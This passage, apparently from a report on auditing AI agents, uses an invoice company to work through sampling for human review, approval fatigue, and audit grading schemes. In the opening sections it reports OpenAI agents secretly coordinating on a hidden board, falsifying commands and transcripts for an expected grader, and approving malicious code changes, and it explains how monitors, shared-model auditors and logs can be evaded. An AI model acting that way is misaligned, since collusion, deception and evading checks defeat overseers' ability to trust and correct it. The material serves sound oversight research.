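The investigation is a useful test of these methods on real contact between agents. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, and also ran some narrower checks.

| Search | Result | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agents considering a warning to humans | 10 hits | Four to seven were false alarms |
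| Falsified commands | 96 transcripts | Missed several cases, including one by the board's founder |
| An earlier, general search for deception | Some misleading descriptions of malicious files | Missed the falsified commands |
| Contact outside the main board | Several other channels | Missed one, which a search for deleted messages happened to find |

The searches worked much better with a narrow question than with a broad one. But nobody knew how many cases the transcripts contained, so these results don't give a detection rate. To get one, a tester has to plant a known number of forbidden messages. If the invoice company plants 50 and a searcher who doesn't know where they are finds 42, the detection rate is 84%, with a plausible range of about 71% to 92%. The tester should also run the same search on traffic from properly isolated agents, where every alarm is false.

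False alarms could easily overwhelm the company. Suppose a test catches 90% of the pairs that are in contact and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If four of the 40,000 pairs of processing agents and checkers are in contact, the test will raise about 404 alarms, of which about four are real. Markers produce far fewer false alarms, so they are a good way to check pairs that another test has flagged.

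The investigators' best check on their own evidence was to trace messages from the board back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI had at first given them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. The investigators drew 100 random messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and found the authors of only three of those 15 in the transcripts. OpenAI later estimated that its selection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and it supplied a much larger set. When the investigators repeated the check, they traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the new set. The invoice company's auditor can do the same by taking random entries from shared systems and looking for the agent's own record of writing each one. If an entry has no such record, the log has a gap. The check can't find messages in channels the auditor didn't sample.

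Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis was a weakness because it was one of the two models in the attack. One analysing agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. A second analysing agent reviewed the description and suggested that it might overstate the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that the analysing agents had lied, but aren't confident they would have noticed if they had. They also say that humans could not have read so much material in the time available. A model from another developer would have been a sensible second reader, at least for a sample of the material.

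### Coordination and likeness

Agents can behave alike without communicating. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on OpenAI's board and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created its own mailbox because the main list had become too long. Wijk and colleagues believe it had the same idea independently. By contrast, a third agent later looked at someone else's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the new convention.

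The board's founder made the opposite mistake. Other agents had found its message and copied the method, but when their replies began to arrive, the founder concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment.

A tester can separate the two explanations by changing what one agent knows and watching the other. Let *x* and *y* be two different pieces of private information that the tester could give to a processing agent, and let *b* be a checker's decision on an invoice. Information has passed between them if

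*P(b | tester gives x) ≠ P(b | tester gives y)*

Suppose the tester gives the processing agent a private note that a certain supplier is trustworthy in 100 runs and a note that it is suspicious in another 100. The invoice, the proposed payment and everything else the checker is supposed to see stay the same. If the checker accepts 71 invoices in the first set and 40 in the second, information from the note has reached it. If it accepts about the same number in both, the note had no visible effect on it, even if the two agents make similar decisions. When there is a difference, the tester can close a suspected channel and repeat the runs. If the difference disappears, that channel carried the information.

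Even then, the agents may not have coordinated deliberately. OpenAI found that in training, agents often wrote notes into shared systems only as a memory aid or to test something, and other agents came across them. Messages addressed to a specific agent, replies, and changes of plan in response are better evidence of coordination. OpenAI's main board contained all of these, including 24,778 messages addressed to specific agents.

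The distinction determines what the company should fix. If a processing agent is influencing a checker through a shared file, removing access to the file solves the problem. If both accept the same forged invoice because they run on the same model, closing every channel between them won't help, and the company needs a different kind of checker.

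## Setting how much to check, and how much humans must check

Each of these tests eventually requires a person to look at individual cases, and the invoice company has four people for that. Its 80 checking agents can examine all 100,000 invoices a month, but someone else has to find out how many faults they miss. The company therefore has to decide how many payments its reviewers should check, and which ones.

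### How many clean checks rule out a fault rate

Suppose a share *r* of the payments that agents approve are faulty, and a reviewer checks *n* of them, picked at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *r* of landing on a good payment, so the chance that all *n* are good is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To rule out a fault rate of *r* with 95% confidence, the company needs enough checks that a clean result would be at most 5% likely at that rate:

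*(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *r*). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *r* the logarithm of 1 − *r* is close to −*r*, so

*n ≈ 3/r*

Ruling out one fault in 1,000 takes 2,995 checks without a single fault. If the reviewer notices only a share *s* of the faults they look at, each check finds one with probability *s·r*, and the number rises to

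*n ≈ 3/(s·r)*

Both formulas assume that the checks find no faults. If the 2,995 checks find one, the company can rule out only fault rates above about 1.6 in 1,000. It also has to set the number of checks beforehand, because if it keeps checking until the result looks good, it no longer has 95% confidence in that result. Even a company with only one faulty payment in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of failing, because 2,995 checks could still find at least one.

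### What four reviewers can establish

The four reviewers together work 640 hours a month. Phone calls to suppliers about changed bank accounts take about 83 hours, and meetings and other duties take more, so suppose each reviewer has 120 hours left for checking. At six minutes a check, the four can check 4,800 payments a month.

If the checkers never miss a fault, 4,800 checks are more than enough. If they catch only half of all faults, they need about 5,990 checks, and 4,800 would only rule out a fault rate above one in 800.

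A company-wide result can also hide a high fault rate in one role. Suppose the processing agents work in 20 equally busy roles, such as freight invoices or rent. If 1% of the payments in one role are faulty and the rest are fine, a random sample of 2,995 payments from the whole company has about a 22% chance of missing all the faults. Ruling out one fault in 1,000 in each role separately takes 20 × 2,995 = 59,900 checks, which is more than a year's work for the four reviewers even if they make no mistakes. The number falls to about 45,000 if the company wants to draw conclusions only about this month's payments, because the reviewers would be checking almost half of them.

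A cheaper plan is to check 150 payments in each role. If all 3,000 checks are done carefully and find no faults, they rule out a fault rate of one in 1,000 or higher overall, and one in 50 or higher in any single role. The company can then add checks in the roles where a fault would cost most.

### What growth does

The formula doesn't include the number of invoices, so if the company grows to a million invoices a month, 2,995 clean checks still rule out a fault rate of one in 1,000. But that rate now means up to 1,000 faulty payments a month instead of 100. To keep the number below 100, the company has to rule out a rate of one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 checks and would need 25 perfect reviewers instead of three.

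*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 proposed code changes a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The paper's main estimate of the increase due to AI itself is smaller, about 1.5-fold. The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

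| Share of proposed changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Together with the growth in volume, these shares imply that roughly nine times as many changes a month got no human review as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment.

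An approval without comment can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. The share of changes that undid earlier ones didn't rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they also say this measure misses many defects, so the company could be building up problems that nobody has counted. The company was an unusually enthusiastic user of AI, so other companies may see smaller effects.

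Automated review can fill part of the gap. Anthropic's reviewer caught about a third of the old bugs in the company's own test. But the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the number of bugs per line had stayed the same and nothing else had caught them, removing a third would still leave more than five times as many bugs as before. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic says that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), found no support for the idea that reviewing with AI removes the difficulty of handling the volume of code that AI creates.

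### Where random samples fail

A random sample can estimate how common a fault is, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous case. If one of the 100,000 invoices is a forgery for $5 million, a sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including it. Accountants deal with this by sampling dollars instead of invoices. If the company pays out $400 million a month and the auditor picks one dollar in every 133,333, the auditor will check about 3,000 payments, including every payment of $133,333 or more. If a forger splits the $5 million into 1,000 small invoices, the auditor can still expect to pick about 37 of them. But this method doesn't work for events that have no dollar amount, such as a change to the supplier record, and a check made after the money has left is too late to prevent the loss.

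Faults also cluster, since copies share their weaknesses and each agent has its own memory. Suppose 500 agents each process 200 invoices, and one agent has a false price list in its memory. Reviewers who check six invoices from every agent would very probably expose the fault. Checking all 200 invoices from only 15 agents would take the same time, 3,000 checks in total, but would have only a 3% chance of including the faulty agent.

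Better sampling won't reveal a shared weakness that nothing has triggered yet, such as a kind of forged letter that all 500 agents would accept. A clean sample from March puts an upper limit on the estimated fault rate for March, but it is evidence about April only if April's invoices are similar. To find such weaknesses, the company has to plant forged letters of its own.

The arithmetic is also invalid if agents can predict which work someone will check. If reviewers check only payments above $10,000, they learn nothing about smaller payments from a clean result. An agent can exploit this without planning to. If its developers correct only the mistakes that reviewers find, it will gradually improve on large payments but not on small ones. In July, OpenAI's agents went further and falsified transcripts for a grader they only expected.

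The company should therefore choose the sample after the agents have finished. It can send the fingerprint of the day's log to the auditor and then draw the sample using a number that nobody, including the finance director, could have predicted, such as the result of that evening's public lottery.

### Checking the cases where agents disagree

Reviewers currently see mostly the cases that agents send them, which tend to be those where the agents disagree or are unsure. This seems sensible because agreement usually suggests that an answer is right. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates when this approach works and when it backfires.

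In the model, nine agents vote on each case. Each agent is wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases. In one case out of ten, all nine rely on the same bad evidence, and each is then wrong 80% of the time. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict in about a quarter of all cases. The table compares ways of choosing that quarter, first with these figures and then with each agent wrong 90% of the time when the shared evidence is bad.

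| Cases the verifier checks | Wrong verdicts, 80% misled | Wrong verdicts, 90% misled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Close votes (5–4 and 6–3) | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| A random selection | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Those where a check helps most | 7.93% | 6.73% |

In the second column of results, checking close votes does worse than checking at random. When the bad evidence misleads each agent 90% of the time, all nine agree on the wrong answer in 0.9⁹, or 39%, of those cases. Ordinary cases are nine times as common, but all nine agree on the right answer in only 0.8⁹, or 13%, of them. As a result, about 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. The best rule in this situation is to check unanimous votes first, which a company that checks only disagreements would not do.

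The verifier also needs its own evidence. If it failed whenever the agents shared bad evidence, checking every verdict in the 80% case would give an error rate of 11.80%, slightly higher than checking none.

These are exact calculations on invented votes, not results from real agents, and the best rule uses probabilities that a company wouldn't know. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest estimating those probabilities from a sample of cases with trusted answers, including both close and unanimous votes. The invoice company should therefore keep sending disagreements to its reviewers, but also send them a random sample of the payments that every agent approved.

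*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It simulated payment errors in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, with people reviewing either only the cases that an AI system flagged or those plus some unflagged ones. Reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate, assuming the system detected every error that AI could in principle find. With ordinary review of unflagged cases added, 25 jurisdictions reached the target even when the system detected fewer errors than the study's standard assumption.

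### What a false alarm costs

Every flag takes a reviewer's time, even a false one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. Its fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions in ordinary use and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one blocks. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. Since there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

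Suppose the invoice company had a checker with the same error rates, sent every flag to a person, and received 100 faulty invoices a month:

| Checker | False alarms | Faults flagged | Review time at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage only | about 8,500 | 93 | 860 hours |
| Both stages | about 400 | 83 | 48 hours |

The four reviewers have 480 hours for checks, so they couldn't keep up with the fast stage. Even with more staff, finding each of its ten extra faults would take about 81 hours of review. At $50 an hour that is roughly $4,000, so the extra alarms save money only if the average fault costs more than that.

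The same reasoning applies to a single case. A check is worth making if

*chance of a fault × chance the reviewer notices it × loss it would prevent > cost of the check*

Six minutes of a reviewer's time costs $5. If a fault would cost $4,000 and the reviewer catches half of all faults, the check saves money on average when the chance of a fault is above one in 400. The company can rank cases this way and start at the top. It also has to set time aside for a random sample, which shows how many faults the other checks miss, because few of its cases would rank high enough to be checked otherwise.

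Two systems of almost equal accuracy can need very different amounts of review. Wang and colleagues cite a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At the invoice company, that difference would mean 9,600 more cases to review each month, which would take 960 hours, so the company should measure how much review each system needs before choosing one.

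### Approval fatigue

All these calculations treat the reviewer's catch rate as fixed, but it falls as people tire. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

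Human approval added almost nothing to the classifier in this test. People rejected only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. If the invoice company's reviewers were as inattentive as the average tester, ruling out a fault rate of one in 1,000 would take about 22,000 checks. If they were as inattentive as testers were after 50 requests, it would take about 60,000.

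Anthropic published the study to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own computers. In a smaller, independent experiment, people were more attentive. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve each action let through about 40% of those seven. With an automated reviewer, about 46% got through. It probably helped the participants that there were only 18 actions and that the requests described each one in plain language.

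A third group in Yan's experiment wrote their own rules in advance, and about 60% of the unwanted actions went through. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved most of the agent's requests. A company writing rules for its agents should therefore choose "never" or "always" wherever it can.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data miss more targets when targets are rare. In one experiment, a tenth of the items were targets. Individuals missed more than half of them, and pooling more people's judgments didn't lower the miss rate. At the invoice company, perhaps one payment in 1,000 is faulty. Mixing known faults into the reviewers' work would make faults less rare and show how many the reviewers catch.

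More human review could make a system less safe. In Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones went through, compared with 42% when a filter passed on only 64% of the actions. An attacker can exploit such a reviewer by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires and didn't measure it in people, so the company can't use the simulation to find its own reviewers' limit. Anthropic's testers do suggest that people get worse within a few dozen requests.

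Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what would happen to the files. Some reports involved both. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests and skipped review when they were short of time.

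### Decisions to reserve for people

People seem to pay more attention to whole plans than to single steps. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command. They may often reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they have at least read it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms moving toward having people review plans, change proposed actions and get a warning before an irreversible step.

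A person's decision is most useful where a mistake would be hard to undo, or where the answer depends on something the agents can't see. There also have to be few enough such decisions for the person to think about each one. At the invoice company, these would be sensible choices:

| Decision | Why a person should make it |
|---|---|
| Accepting a supplier's new bank account | It takes a phone call to a number from outside the supplier record |
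| Releasing a very large payment | The bank may be unable to recall it |
| Changing the checkers' model, instructions or permissions | Every later check depends on it |
| Adding anyone to the list of exceptions to separate duties | The checks no longer protect against that person |
| Restarting the agents after forbidden contact | The agents' own records may be false |

An approval request has to show the consequences of the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Someone who sees only "approve $9,800 to supplier 4471" can't know that it is the sixth such payment this week, each just under the $10,000 limit.

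Apart from the phone calls, the reviewers' 480 hours could go on the following:

| Task | Cases a month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of payments that every agent approved | 3,000 | 300 |
| Cases that agents or programs flag | 500 | 50 |
| Planted faults, mixed in with the rest | 300 | 30 |
| Reserved decisions, at half an hour each | 200 | 100 |

If reviewers catch only half of the planted faults, 3,000 clean checks rule out a fault rate of one in 500 or higher. The company can publish that weaker claim, hire more reviewers, or combine two months of samples to get close to one in 1,000. Combining samples works only if the agents and their work stayed the same over both months.

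### The case against approval as a formality

Even with a well-chosen list, people can start approving actions without checking them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. A reviewer who only approves invoices gradually gets out of practice at calculating them, and so becomes less able to notice a wrong one. People are also more likely to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own. The paper argues from earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, so it is still unclear how quickly these abilities decline in people who supervise agents.

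Their remedies include rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and deliberately making quick approval harder. At the invoice company, a reviewer could work out the amount and the account from the documents before seeing what the agents proposed. Each reviewer could also process some invoices from scratch every month. Both tasks would take longer than six minutes a case, so the company would have to check a smaller sample.

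An auditor can question approvers to test whether they understand what they approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for AI developers. An auditor picks a piece of work, prepares without telling the staff responsible, and then calls them to a meeting at short notice to explain it without an AI system's help. If they can't, any release that depends on the work has to wait. The same approach would suit the invoice company's 200 reserved decisions. If approvers couldn't explain a quarter of their decisions, nine interviews about randomly chosen decisions would have at least a 90% chance of finding one they couldn't explain. If they couldn't explain 5%, the same chance would require 45 interviews. The interviews may also lead approvers to check more, since a 1996 experiment cited in the paper found that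 people verify more when they feel accountable for a decision.

Given how badly Anthropic's testers did, a company would probably be right to drop human approval for routine steps and rely on the classifier, since tired reviewers would do better work elsewhere. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A reviewer can also refuse to go along with a dishonest director. That protection is lost if the reviewer approves everything without reading it, even where the law requires human oversight and the company can show a signature for each payment. If its reviewers can't explain what they approved, the company should tell its auditor and customers that software approves the payments.

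## Grading the audit and signing the opinion

Customers who hear that software approves the payments will ask who checks the software. "An independent auditor" is a vague answer, because it could mean an outside firm using the same model as the agents or an internal team using a very different one. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed reporting three grades instead, each from 0 to 3. P, for principal, depends on who controls the auditor. S, for substrate, measures how far the auditor and the audited system avoid sharing components such as the model, tools, safety filters and servers. E, for evidence, measures how well the evidence resists falsification, using the four levels already described for the company's logs.

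| Grade | P: control of the auditor | S: shared components | E: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents or their operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Some components differ, but the tools are still shared | Logs held by the operator or provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model vendor and different tools | Signed records in a witnessed log |
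| 3 | An auditor that a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Models from several vendors plus a fixed program for the decisive checks, all disclosed and verifiable | Records produced under attestation |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, one for each protection, because defeating any one protection is enough to get an undeserved favourable opinion. A director who controls the auditor can get any opinion signed, an auditor that uses the agents' model tends to miss the forgeries the agents miss, and anyone who can rewrite the records can make them support any story. An audit by a regulator's appointee therefore still gets a 0 if the auditor uses the company's own model and relies on the agents' own reports.

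### The seven steps

The protocol produces the grades in a fixed order, and an outsider can verify each step.

1. **Inventory.** The auditor lists every agent with its tools, credentials and memory, and does the same for any agent that helps with the audit. An outsider can compare the list with the login system.
2. **Control.** The auditor maps who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each side, using contracts and payment records. This map determines P.
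3. **Components.** Both sides disclose their models, versions, tools, filters and hosting, which determines S.
4. **Evidence.** The auditor notes where each record came from and grades it. E is the lowest grade among the records that the opinion depends on.
5. **Probing.** The auditor attacks the agents, for example with hidden instructions, using a model that differs from theirs by at least one grade of S. An outsider can repeat some of the attacks.
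6. **Decision.** A named person weighs the evidence and either signs the opinion or refuses.
7. **Report.** The auditor publishes the opinion, all three grades and the minimum for that type of system. If anyone has measured the auditor's own performance, the report includes its false-alarm rate.

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest minimums of (1, 1, 1) for low-risk systems, (2, 2, 2) for high-risk ones and (3, 2, 3) where lives depend on the system, but they call these placeholders.

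If either side won't disclose its components, S can't be higher than 1, because both sides may be using the same ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect vendors to object to this cap.

The protocol also lets AI systems gather evidence and suggest findings at any grade, but they can never issue the opinion. The person who signs must have the authority to withhold it. An employee whom the finance director can overrule wouldn't qualify, even if they read the evidence carefully.

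### Three audits of the invoice company

The cheapest option is a self-report, in which the company's agents summarise their own exceptions every month. The agents review themselves, using their own model and their own account of events, so the grades are (0, 0, 0). Ghanem and Al-Bander claim that most dashboards provide no more than this today.

In an internal audit, the company's audit team has a second agent match the invoices again. This agent belongs to the same model family as the first and reads logs that the provider controls, so the grades are (1, 0, 1) and the overall grade is still 0. The head of internal audit reports to the board, but the scale has no level between a team in the same reporting line and a separate organisation, so the reform that separated the company's duties doesn't raise P.

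The company could also pay an outside firm to repeat the matching with another vendor's model and a fixed program. If the agents also run under attestation and a witnessed log holds their signed tool calls, the grades are (2, 3, 3) and the overall grade is 2. To raise the overall grade to 3, the company would have to change who appoints and pays the firm, not the technology.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how often such audits would reveal a fault that the audited agent had missed. They considered four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that suppresses an alarm, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an operator rewriting the log afterwards, and secret coordination between the audited and auditing agents.

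| Audit | (P, S, E) | Grade | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider logs | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, different models, fixed program, attested records | (2, 3, 3) | 2 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed log | (2, 0, 2) | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
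| Internal team, different models, fixed program, attested records | (1, 3, 3) | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, different models, fixed program, provider logs | (3, 3, 1) | 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Suggested minimum for high-risk systems | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |

These percentages all follow from numbers that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose. None of them was measured, so it would be a mistake to quote them as the detection rates of real audits.

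### The arithmetic behind the percentages

If a fault leaves no record that the auditor could use, the detection rate is zero. Otherwise it is the product of two probabilities:

*share brought to light = chance of catching a fault the agents missed × chance of reporting it*

The chance of reporting depends on P, and Ghanem and Al-Bander set it at 0 for self-review, 0.6 for an internal team, 0.9 for a firm the company pays, and 1 for an auditor a third party appoints. The chance of catching a fault depends on S and rises from 9.9% at grade 0 to 29.0%, 50.9% and 85.9% at the next three grades.

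The 9.9% comes from the common-cause model. Suppose the processing agents miss 100 faulty invoices. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90 of these misses come from weaknesses of the model family, so an auditing agent from that family misses the same 90. It catches almost all of the other ten, on average 9.9, which is 9.9% of the misses. The internal team then reports 60% of what its agent catches, or 5.9% of the misses (0.6 × 9.9%).

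On the assumption that only five of the 100 misses have a shared cause, the outside firm's system, which uses different models, misses those five and about nine of the other 95, so it catches 85.9%. The firm reports nine out of ten findings, or 77.3% of the 100 misses (0.9 × 85.9%). For duplicate invoices and rewritten logs, the rate is 90%, because the fixed program is assumed to catch every duplicate and the witnessed log to expose every rewrite, so only the chance of reporting lowers the rate.

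The internal audit's two zeros have a different cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that neither a rewritten log nor secret coordination leaves a usable record below E = 2, so different values for catching and reporting wouldn't change these zeros. The 5.9% is much less certain. It falls to 2.0% if 95% of misses are shared and the team reports 40% of its findings, and rises to 15.7% if 80% of misses are shared and the team reports 80% of its findings.

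The model counts only what the second agent finds, not what people on the audit team find for themselves. A team that also phones suppliers and checks a random sample of payments would do better than 5.9%. The model also doesn't penalize false alarms, so an auditor that flagged all 100,000 invoices would look excellent.

The invoice company can put its own measurements into the formula. In the hypothetical test of four kinds of checker, the copy of the worker's model caught 40 of the worker's 100 errors. An internal team using that copy would expose 0.6 × 40%, or 24%, of such errors, which is four times the published figure.

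### Where the lowest grade misleads

Ghanem and Al-Bander compared several ways of combining the grades across all 64 possible audits. For each audit, they converted the combined grade and the detection rate for the kind of fault it catches least often to a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest rate matters because a forger can choose the attack.

| Way of combining the grades | Claims too much | Claims too little |
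|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.2% of audits | 4.7% |
| Lowest grade | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product of the three | 15.6% | 34.4% |

The average overstates an audit by a median of 0.33, a third of the scale, because a high grade for the auditor's independence can hide worthless records. The case for using the lowest grade instead of the product is weaker, since the two rank audits about equally well. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade partly because it is easy to read and shows which part of the audit is weakest.

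The grade still puts some audits in the wrong order. Among the 1,158 pairs of audits with different grades, the higher-graded audit had a better worst case in 70.5%, an equal one in 24.2% and a worse one in 5.4%. For example, the regulator's auditor with provider logs gets a 1 but finds no rewritten logs, while the outside firm with the company's own model family gets a 0 but finds at least 8.9% of every kind of fault.

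An internal team with different models also does better in its worst case than an audit that just meets the high-risk minimum (51.6% against 45.8%), although its grade is lower. This result depends on the generous assumption that models from several vendors share only 5% of their misses, even on faults the fixed program can't settle. If they share as many as an ordinary pair of vendors, the internal team falls to 30.6%, below the high-risk minimum, which matches its lower grade. The outside firm with different models then falls from 77.3% to 45.8%, no better than the high-risk minimum.

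On either assumption, the internal team with different models does far better than an outside firm using the company's model family, which reaches only 8.9%. A company could therefore spend a lot on an outside audit and be less protected than if it had given its own auditors another vendor's model. But this comparison assumes the internal team reports 60% of its findings whoever is at fault. If the finance director were responsible for a false supplier and could suppress nine out of ten findings, the internal team's rate would fall to about 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's.

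The invoice company should probably improve its records first. Starting from (1, 1, 1), raising P or S to 3 keeps the worst case at zero because two kinds of fault still leave no usable record, while raising E to 2 lifts it to 17.4%. The overall grade stays at 1 whichever grade rises, so customers need to see all three grades to notice the difference.

### The study that would calibrate the scale

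Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing the chosen numbers with measurements by planting faults in test agents. Researchers would plant the four kinds of fault above and a fifth, records falsified before anyone signs them. Only attested records can expose the fifth kind, so if the model included it, every audit below E = 3 would have a worst case of zero, even one that meets the high-risk minimum.

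Auditing agents at each grade of S would then examine the same cases, both alone and in panels of three or more. Because the researchers know where every fault is, they could count how many misses each auditor shares with the agent it audits. They would count separately for each kind of fault and report a margin of error. The main test is whether S predicts the overlap. If a model from another vendor shared as many misses as one from the same family, there would be no reason to rank grade 2 above grade 0.

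This study varies the auditing models but not the auditors' employers, so it would not test the reporting rates of 0.6 and 0.9. The invoice company's board could get some evidence by planting a few faults that would embarrass management and counting how many the audit team reports.

Ghanem and Al-Bander mention only one outside use of the protocol, by Certisyn, the company that found truncated pages in its own register. Certisyn gave its published records a P of 2 and an E of 2, but a self-assigned grade is a claim at P = 0. Certisyn also tested its checking program on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms, which rules out a false-alarm rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. It planted faults too, but not the ones in the protocol, so the test doesn't show how often an auditor and an agent miss the same fault.

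### AVERI's assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. Its first author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded AVERI, a non-profit that advocates independent safety audits of the leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

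| Level | Typical audit | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, mostly testing a system through its public interface | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months, with internal documents and staff interviews | Negligence and selectively reported results | Long-running concealment, and problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more |
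| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers AAL-1 achievable now, AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible today.

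These levels are meant for companies that develop the most capable models, so the invoice company wouldn't buy one. But they take into account how much the auditor examined, which the three grades leave out. A firm that spent three weeks on a tenth of the company's activities could still get (2, 3, 3). Conversely, an auditor at AAL-2 could spend months inside a company while relying on logs the company can alter and using the company's own model to read them. Only the methods listed for AAL-4 include separate teams with no shared dependencies. A customer would learn most from the grades together with a description of the auditor's access and time.

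The two schemes also differ on internal audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats it as not independent enough for any level, while in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model an internal team can find many times more faults than an outside firm. I think each is right for a different reader. The board can use an internal team's findings because it can protect the team and question it directly, but a customer can't tell whether someone overruled the team before publication.

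A third scheme is closer to the invoice company's situation because it covers agents that banks and similar institutions use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes three levels of assurance about an agent in its own working environment. The institution vouches for the agent at the first two levels and an independent party at the third. A separate flag shows whether the agent's benchmark results are comparable with other systems'. The flag is separate because an agent that works reliably at one bank may still be worse than a competitor's.

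### What the opinion should state

A grade describes the audit, but customers also need to know what the auditor found. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) says the auditor should specify four things before reaching a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor then finds the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. If it is undecidable, the auditor has to name the missing record.

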